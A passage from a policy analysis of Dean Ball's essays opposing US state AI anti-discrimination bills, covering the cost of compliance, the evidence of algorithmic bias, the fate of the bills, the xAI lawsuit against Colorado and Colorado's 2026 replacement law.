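Ball could reasonably reply, and in part did, that the study dates from before ChatGPT, when most AI systems had one narrow purpose. A company can now use the same general-purpose model for hiring and marketing, so the covered share could be much higher than 10%, which was only an assumption. In a 2022 survey by the German initiative appliedAI, 33% of European AI startups thought their systems would be high-risk. At that share, the cost rises to about 5.6%, which is within the range Ball called normal. But startups that sell AI are not typical of the companies that use it, and most spending on chatbots would still go to uncovered tasks such as writing code.

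A percentage of AI spending is also a poor measure of compliance costs for cheap tools. If an employer screens résumés with a chatbot subscription that costs a few hundred dollars a year, 20 hours of a manager's time on the impact assessment will cost more than the software. This supports Ball's complaint about ordinary businesses better than the 17% does. But he exaggerated the number of assessments. Both HB 1709 and Virginia's bill let one assessment cover "a comparable set" of systems and accepted similar assessments that a company had written for other laws. An employer could probably have combined résumé parsing with résumé filtering, but not with salary setting.

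No version of the calculation gives the cost of the state bills, because Renda and colleagues estimated the cost of the EU's 2021 proposal. Human oversight and robustness made up 63% of their total, and the state bills had no equivalent general requirements for either. The bills instead required impact assessments, explanations and appeals that the study had not priced. The researchers also left out external legal advice, which could be among the largest expenses under an American law with an uncertain duty of care. They valued staff time at €32 an hour, which most of the experts they consulted thought too low for AI specialists. Ball therefore had no sound estimate to support his claim that, even at the low end of his range, the bills would rank among the most significant American technology laws of his lifetime, and his critics had no estimate of their own.

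### How much discrimination the bills would have prevented

Ball compared these costs with a small number of known harms. He cited a *Washington Post* survey of police departments that found eight false arrests caused by facial recognition, among thousands of arrests, and noted that none of the charges had stood. He knew of no study comparing this error rate with that of police working without AI, but said he would bet that the AI's was lower. Eight is a minimum, since police do not always disclose that they used the software. These arrests are also nearly irrelevant to the bills, because Virginia's applied to companies, not government bodies, and its list of consequential decisions included parole but not arrest. Colorado's list left out criminal justice.

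Ball's other example, the health-care algorithm, is better evidence, and it favours prevention more than he allowed. *Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm used to manage the health of populations* (Obermeyer et al., 2019) found that the software predicted how much patients would cost, and that hospitals treated this prediction as a measure of how ill the patients were. Correcting the bias would have raised the Black share of patients selected for extra help from 17.7% to 46.5%. The researchers discovered the bias because they had the records of a whole hospital system, and no single patient could have noticed it. Comparing the health of Black and white patients with the same score would have revealed the problem before any hospital used the software.

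Rejected job applicants have the same difficulty detecting discrimination, because disparate impact shows up only in the results for everyone who applied, which the employer or its software supplier holds. Ball argued that companies often find discrimination in testing, and he relied on existing law to address the rest. The Reason Foundation's *Proposed artificial intelligence legislation would drive innovation out of Texas* likewise called the Texas bill redundant. But existing law works only if somebody detects the discrimination, and it does not generally require companies to look for it.

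Recent experiments suggest that language models show bias when screening job applicants, though not always against the groups one might expect. An, Huang, Lin and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring gender and racial biases in large language models*, had five models score about 361,000 résumés with randomly assigned names. The models gave women higher scores than equally qualified men but marked down Black men, which would change a candidate's chance of being hired by about one to three percentage points. Karvonen and Marks (2025), in *Robustly Improving LLM Fairness in Realistic Settings via Interpretability*, found differences of up to 12% in interview rates after adding realistic details about the employer. Their models favoured Black over white candidates and women over men, and instructions not to discriminate did not reliably stop this. Both studies were simulations using models that companies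 have since replaced, so they do not show how many real applicants lost jobs. But their results differ enough that an employer cannot guess which group a tool will disadvantage and has to test it.

A lending case from July 2025 supports both sides. The student lender Earnest agreed to pay Massachusetts $2.5 million after the state's attorney general alleged that its AI underwriting disadvantaged Black and Hispanic applicants, partly because it factored in the average default rate at an applicant's college. The attorney general used existing consumer protection and fair lending laws, as Ball said states could. But the settlement required Earnest to test its models and write risk assessments, much as the bills would have required in advance. Existing law had also become less dependable by then, because President Trump had ordered federal agencies in April 2025 to give disparate impact cases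 low priority, though private plaintiffs and states could still bring them.

Some supporters of regulation thought Virginia's bill would prevent too little. On 16 February 2025, in a letter published by the Electronic Privacy Information Center (EPIC, 2025), a group of consumer privacy advocates urged the state's senators to oppose the bill unless they amended it. The advocates supported its goal but wrote that it "falls far short" and would leave Virginians without meaningful protections unless it was substantially improved.

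The draft before the Senate exempted many insurers that state or federal regulators already supervised, and it treated banks as compliant if their regulators had issued guidance on high-risk AI. It also exempted health-care providers that used AI recommendations that took effect only if a clinician acted on them, so it would probably not have covered the algorithm that Obermeyer and colleagues studied. An employer could avoid the main duties by having a person meaningfully consider each application. These exemptions would have reduced the costs that Ball feared, but they would also have left out many decisions the bill's supporters most wanted to cover.

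## The essays' influence, the fate of the bills and Ball's White House role

Ball had a modest audience when he wrote about the state bills. In April 2025, two months after the essay, he wrote in Hyperdimensional's *Take Off* that the newsletter had more than 7,500 readers. Any wider influence depended on other people repeating the argument, and there are few documented cases of this.

### Who used the essays

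The January essay on Texas reached a business audience within about a week, when Fortune published *Texas legislature to consider tough AI bill* (Meyer, 2025). The article quoted Ball's prediction of mass censorship, his remark about the Brussels Effect and his argument about paperwork. HB 1709 required a new impact assessment within 90 days of any "intentional and substantial modification" to a system. Ball wrote that companies modify frontier language models almost monthly, so anyone using one would constantly be rewriting these assessments. That would follow only if each update counted as substantial.

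Meyer also quoted a critic of Ball's view. Matthew Scherer of the Center for Democracy and Technology, a digital rights group, said the Texas bill was "not nearly as broad or as burdensome" as the EU act. Scherer thought the bill was too weak, because a company could escape it by having an employee rubber-stamp the software's recommendations.

Some people who already followed AI policy used the February essay. Timothy B. Lee sent it to his readers, and a commenter on Hyperdimensional said the essay had prompted them to write a survey of the state bills for BillTrack50.

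The R Street Institute (2025), a free-market think tank, also cited the essay in a letter of 20 February 2025 urging Governor Glenn Youngkin of Virginia to veto HB 2094. R Street described the bill as building on the EU's "failed regulatory model", citing only Ball's essay for this claim. The claim was too strong, because Virginia's drafters had borrowed only a few provisions. R Street also argued, as Ball had, that existing civil rights law was enough and that even the EU had given up on AI liability. But R Street already opposed the bill before the essay appeared. Adam Thierer, who co-signed the letter, had testified against the bill on 27 January, more than two weeks before Ball published.

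Two later events are harder to connect to Ball. The first is FPF's withdrawal from the working group on 25 February, twelve days after his essay. In a statement added to a page published the previous October (Future of Privacy Forum, 2024), Jules Polonetsky blamed inaccurate claims by "some critics opposed to state AI legislation" on social media and elsewhere. He feared that misperceptions about the group would damage FPF's wider reputation. Ball had made the most detailed version of the charge about European regulation, which Polonetsky denied directly. But Polonetsky did not name Ball, and he also rebutted an op-ed about FPF's government grants, a subject Ball's essay did not mention. Ball himself had written that FPF "now disclaims any involvement" in the bills, so the dispute had begun before his essay appeared.

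The second is an inquiry by Senator Ted Cruz, the Texas Republican who chaired the Senate Commerce Committee. In a letter to Polonetsky on 7 April (Senate Commerce Committee, 2025), Cruz asked for the names of everyone at FPF who had worked with the lawmakers' group since January 2024 and a list of its meetings. He wrote that FPF had helped develop the Virginia, Texas and Colorado texts, and complained that it would not name members outside the steering committee. This overlaps with Ball's account, but Cruz did not cite him or mention Europe. Cruz was mainly interested in federal grants FPF had received under President Biden, and suspected FPF had left the group because of President Trump's orders against "equity" programmes.

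Cruz's footnotes include one piece of evidence that Ball had not used, a comment letter that an FPF lawyer submitted on Connecticut's Senate Bill 2 in February 2024. The letter shows that FPF commented openly on at least one sponsor's bill, but not that it drafted the bill.

### Virginia, Texas and the other states

Youngkin vetoed HB 2094 on 24 March 2025 (Levi and Ridgway, *Veto of Virginia AI Bill Raises Questions*, 2025). In his veto statement, quoted in Pluribus News' *Youngkin AI veto signals growing anti-regulation push* (2025), he wrote that the bill would harm job creation, business investment and the availability of new technology, and would place "onerous burdens" on business owners. R Street shared these concerns, but so did the US Chamber of Commerce, which had warned Youngkin about the effect on small businesses. Because so many groups were asking for the same thing, nobody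 can say how much a footnote to Ball mattered.

Some of the bill's critics wanted more regulation. Grace Gedye of Consumer Reports said after the veto that the bill would have let many companies evade its requirements, and that legislators "should be setting their sights higher". Michelle Maldonado, the bill's sponsor, had already said she was prepared to reintroduce it.

Texas had changed course ten days earlier. MultiState's *Texas AI Bill 2.0* (2025) describes how Giovanni Capriglione replaced HB 1709 with HB 149, which kept the old bill's title but dropped its high-risk category and nearly all of its duties for private companies, including impact assessments. The new bill barred companies from developing or deploying AI with the intent to discriminate unlawfully, and a disparate impact was not enough to prove intent. The new Texas AI Council could not issue binding rules. HB 149 also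 banned discrimination by political viewpoint, a provision that reflected conservative complaints about social media.

The rewrite removed most of what Ball had objected to since October. Ball had said that without disparate impact the paperwork would serve no purpose. Capriglione banned intentional discrimination and dropped the paperwork. There is no record of Capriglione crediting Ball, and venture capital firms and free-market groups had also been campaigning against the bills.

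MultiState, a government affairs firm that tracks state bills, wrote that Capriglione had worked closely with the lawmakers' group and that the old bill, HB 1709, followed many of the main features of James Maroney's bill in Connecticut. This account of the bill's origins helps Ball's case. It does not contradict FPF's denial, which concerned its own staff, because one legislator could have borrowed from another.

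Youngkin's veto ended Virginia's bill. The original Texas bill was already dead, and Pluribus News reported that bills in two more of the twelve states on Ball's list, Maryland and New Mexico, had died or appeared dead. Connecticut's bill faced a veto threat. Scherer still saw strong bills in California, Massachusetts and New York, and blamed short legislative sessions and budget crises for the losses elsewhere.

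None of the twelve had enacted a law like Colorado's by May 2026, when the Future of Privacy Forum wrote that the failure of such bills elsewhere had left Colorado an outlier. Several did regulate AI or automated decisions in other ways. Texas enacted HB 149 in June 2025. Illinois's August 2024 law on AI in employment decisions took effect in January 2026. Ball had expected agency rules in California, and the state's privacy agency completed rules on the subject in September 2025. Connecticut passed a broader AI law in 2026. Mills (2026), in *Colorado AI Rules Head to October Hearing Amid Lawsuit*, reports that since 1 October Connecticut employers cannot defend against a discrimination claim by pointing to their use of an automated system. They will have to make more detailed disclosures about automated hiring tools from October 2027.

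The AI bills may have stalled because they lacked business support comparable to that behind the privacy laws Ball took as his precedent. Nineteen states had enacted privacy laws by March 2025, and Pluribus News traced most of them to an industry-approved framework that Virginia passed in 2021. Companies could accept the privacy laws that spread most widely, even if some of the laws' concepts came from Europe. After January 2025, the AI bills also faced a hostile White House. Levi and Ridgway thought that Youngkin's veto might mark the point when AI regulation became a partisan issue.

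### Ball at the White House

Ball joined the White House Office of Science and Technology Policy (OSTP) in mid-April 2025 as Senior Policy Advisor for AI and Emerging Technology. Nihill reported the appointment in *OSTP taps policy scholar Dean Ball as AI, emerging tech advisor* and highlighted Ball's defence of the federal AI Safety Institute, whose mostly probationary staff were at risk from Trump's dismissals. The article did not mention the state bills.

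In August, Ball wrote in Hyperdimensional's *Know Thyself* that Michael Kratsios, the director of OSTP, had asked him to join the office and lead the drafting of America's AI Action Plan, the administration's AI strategy. The Foundation for American Innovation's *Dean Ball to join FAI as Senior Fellow* (2025) credits him with a "key role" in the drafting, and the National Cryptologic Foundation's biography, *Dean Woodley Ball*, calls him the "primary staff drafter". None of these sources attributes particular passages to Ball or says that the essays led to his appointment.

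The White House published the plan in July 2025. Two of its recommendations concern matters that Ball had written about:

- **State laws.** Agencies were to consider a state's AI rules when they awarded AI-related funding, and to limit the money if the rules could make it less effective. The plan also said that the federal government should not interfere with prudent state laws that did not unduly restrict innovation.
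- **The NIST framework.** The National Institute of Standards and Technology was to remove references to diversity, equity and inclusion, misinformation and climate change from its AI Risk Management Framework.

The second recommendation is close to Ball's February essay, which named the framework among the Biden-era documents that emphasized algorithmic discrimination. It was also relevant to the bills, which pointed companies to the framework. The plan was milder on state laws than Ball's essays might suggest. Ball had wanted legislatures to abandon the bills and worried that federal preemption was becoming harder. The plan would have put financial pressure on states but left their laws in force.

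Dille reports in *Dean Ball Departs OSTP Returns to FAI* that Ball left on 11 August. Ball wrote that he doubted he was the best person to run the plan day to day, missed writing in public and was expecting his first child. He said he did not leave because of a policy disagreement.

The administration's policy on state AI laws became much more aggressive after Ball left. Congress had twice failed to preempt these laws, first in the "Big Beautiful Bill" budget law and then in the annual defence bill (Ropes & Gray, *Trump Attempts to Preempt State AI Regulation Through Executive Order*, 2025). On 11 December 2025 Trump instead signed an executive order, which *Trump Signs Executive Order to Preempt State AI Laws* (Arroyo, 2025) describes as aimed at a "patchwork" of state rules. He told the attorney general to set up an AI Litigation Task Force to sue states over their AI laws, and the commerce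 secretary to publish an evaluation of laws that conflicted with federal policy (Economic Policy Institute, *Executive Order to challenge or deter state laws*).

Ropes & Gray called the order consistent with the plan's deregulatory priorities. That fairly describes its aims, but suing a state is a different method from weighing its laws in a funding decision. An executive order cannot preempt a state law by itself; a court must find that the law conflicts with the Constitution or a federal statute.

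Ball's writing had by then moved towards alternatives to state regulation. When he joined OSTP, he had just finished an essay proposing a framework for the private governance of AI. In his August farewell he wrote that the private sector would lead in developing American AI, "including many crucial aspects of its governance". In June 2026 he announced that he was joining OpenAI to lead a new team called Strategic Futures and work on the company's frontier AI policy and internal governance (Axios, *AI scholar Dean Ball says he's heading to OpenAI*, 2026). His start date was 6 July (Republic World, *Who Is Dean Ball?*). OpenAI makes the chatbot in Ball's résumé example and was one of the companies he had listed as funders of FPF.

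### The lawsuit against Colorado's act

Colorado's act was the only one of its kind that federal lawyers could challenge. The legislature had failed to agree on amendments in 2025 and postponed the act's start from 1 February to 30 June 2026. On 9 April 2026, xAI, Elon Musk's AI company and developer of the Grok chatbot, sued the state's attorney general, Philip Weiser, in federal court. According to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *xAI v. Weiser*, the company made six constitutional claims, based on free speech, interstate commerce, due process and equal protection. It argued that the act violated free speech by making developers "embed the state's preferred views into the very fabric of AI systems", as quoted in Bloomberg Law's *Elon Musk’s xAI Sues Colorado Over AI Anti-Discrimination Law* (2026).

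The Justice Department joined the case on xAI's side on 24 April. The National Law Review called this the first federal attempt to invalidate a state AI law under Trump's December order. The department relied on the Fourteenth Amendment's guarantee of equal protection, which strictly limits when a government may treat people differently by race or sex. Its complaint, quoted by the Clearinghouse, makes the argument in steps:

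1. The act required deployers to watch their systems' results for differences between groups and to correct them, before any court had found the differences unlawful.
2. Some differences are inevitable.
3. A company afraid of liability would therefore adjust its system until the groups' results matched.
4. The state would in effect have made companies take race and sex into account.

The Justice Department (2026) added that the act exempted discrimination meant to increase diversity or redress historical discrimination. This is the department's stronger argument because the exemption appears in the text of the act, while the steps above depend on a prediction about how companies would behave. The act also covered only unlawful differences, so an employer with a job-related reason for a disparity had no duty to remove it.

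Ball and the department both objected to liability for unintended effects, and xAI's free speech claim resembles Ball's prediction that developers would censor their models. But Ball made a policy argument about costs and benefits, and he relied on existing civil rights law, which the department's reasoning could weaken. Title VII makes employers liable for hiring tests that have an unjustified disparate impact, so they already have a reason to compare results by race and sex. If checking for disparities and correcting them violates equal protection, Title VII's disparate impact rule is open to the same challenge.

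No court has ruled on any of this. On 27 April, at the parties' request, a magistrate judge barred Weiser from starting any enforcement or investigation until 14 days after a decision on xAI's request for a preliminary injunction, which would block the law while the case continued. The bar also covered any replacement law passed in the same session. xAI has until 28 days after Colorado adopts its final rules to make the request. Davis Wright Tremaine's *Colorado AI Act Repealed and Replaced by Narrower Statute* (2026) gave the deadline as 11 June, but under the order it depends on when the rules are adopted. The docket up to 16 November contains no such request.

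### Colorado's replacement law

Both houses passed the replacement, SB 26-189, by large majorities, and Governor Jared Polis signed it in mid-May 2026. It regulates "automated decision-making technology" that processes personal data and "materially influences" a consequential decision. The technology's output must be more than a minor factor in the decision and must affect the outcome, for example by ranking people.

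| | 2024 act | 2026 law |
|---|---|---|
| Duty of reasonable care to prevent discrimination | Developers and deployers | Removed |
| Risk management policy and impact assessment | Deployers | Removed |
| Reporting discrimination to the attorney general | Developers and deployers | Removed |
| Documents from developer to deployer | Required, including information on bias | Required, covering uses, training data and known limitations |
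| Notice before the decision | Required | Required, but shorter |
| Explanation, correction of data and human review after an adverse decision | Required, with human review where technically feasible | Required, with human review where commercially reasonable |
| Small deployers | Exempt from some duties | No exemption |
| Enforcement | Attorney general only | Attorney general only, usually after 60 days to fix the violation |

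The retailer with the résumé-ranking program would still have to tell applicants it was using the program. Within 30 days of rejecting someone, it would have to explain the program's role and how to ask for a review. The reviewer would need the authority to overturn the decision and could not simply defer to the software. But the retailer would no longer have to test for discrimination or document the risk of it.

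The new law largely takes Ball's approach of leaving discrimination to existing law. In suits under Colorado's anti-discrimination statutes, courts will now divide liability between developers and deployers according to fault. Developers are generally not liable if a customer uses their product in a way they did not intend. The Future of Privacy Forum pointed out that companies have lost the old act's list of steps that would have counted as reasonable care and may find the courts less predictable.

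The Future of Privacy Forum reads Colorado's 2024 act as covering advertising, so Ball's worry about job advertisements on social networks was justified there. The 2026 law also settled that question by exempting advertising.

The notices only partly solve the detection problem that supporters of the original bills wanted to address. A rejected applicant will learn that software ranked the applications and can check the data it used, but will not see how it treated everyone else. Most health-care companies are also largely exempt, so the law would probably not cover an algorithm like the one that underestimated how ill Black patients were.

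The Future of Privacy Forum attributes the change to Polis's reservations, business complaints about cost, a shift toward deregulation in 2025 and the lack of similar laws elsewhere. Davis Wright Tremaine also cites pressure from xAI's lawsuit. Neither mentions Ball. Much of what the lawsuit challenged may now be gone, because the new law contains no duty to prevent algorithmic discrimination. xAI can amend its complaint to challenge what remains.

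SB 26-189 is due to take effect on 1 January 2027. Weiser's office published draft rules on 11 August and scheduled a hearing for 26 October, according to Mills. Even after the law takes effect, the April order will prevent Weiser from enforcing it until the court rules on the injunction.

Unlike Colorado, which repealed its risk management requirements, the EU has postponed its own. An amendment known as the Digital Omnibus, in force since 27 July 2026, moved the AI Act's rules for high-risk uses such as hiring and lending from August 2026 to 2 December 2027, and those for AI in regulated products to 2 August 2028. Ball had written in February 2025 that some Europeans already thought the act had gone too far.
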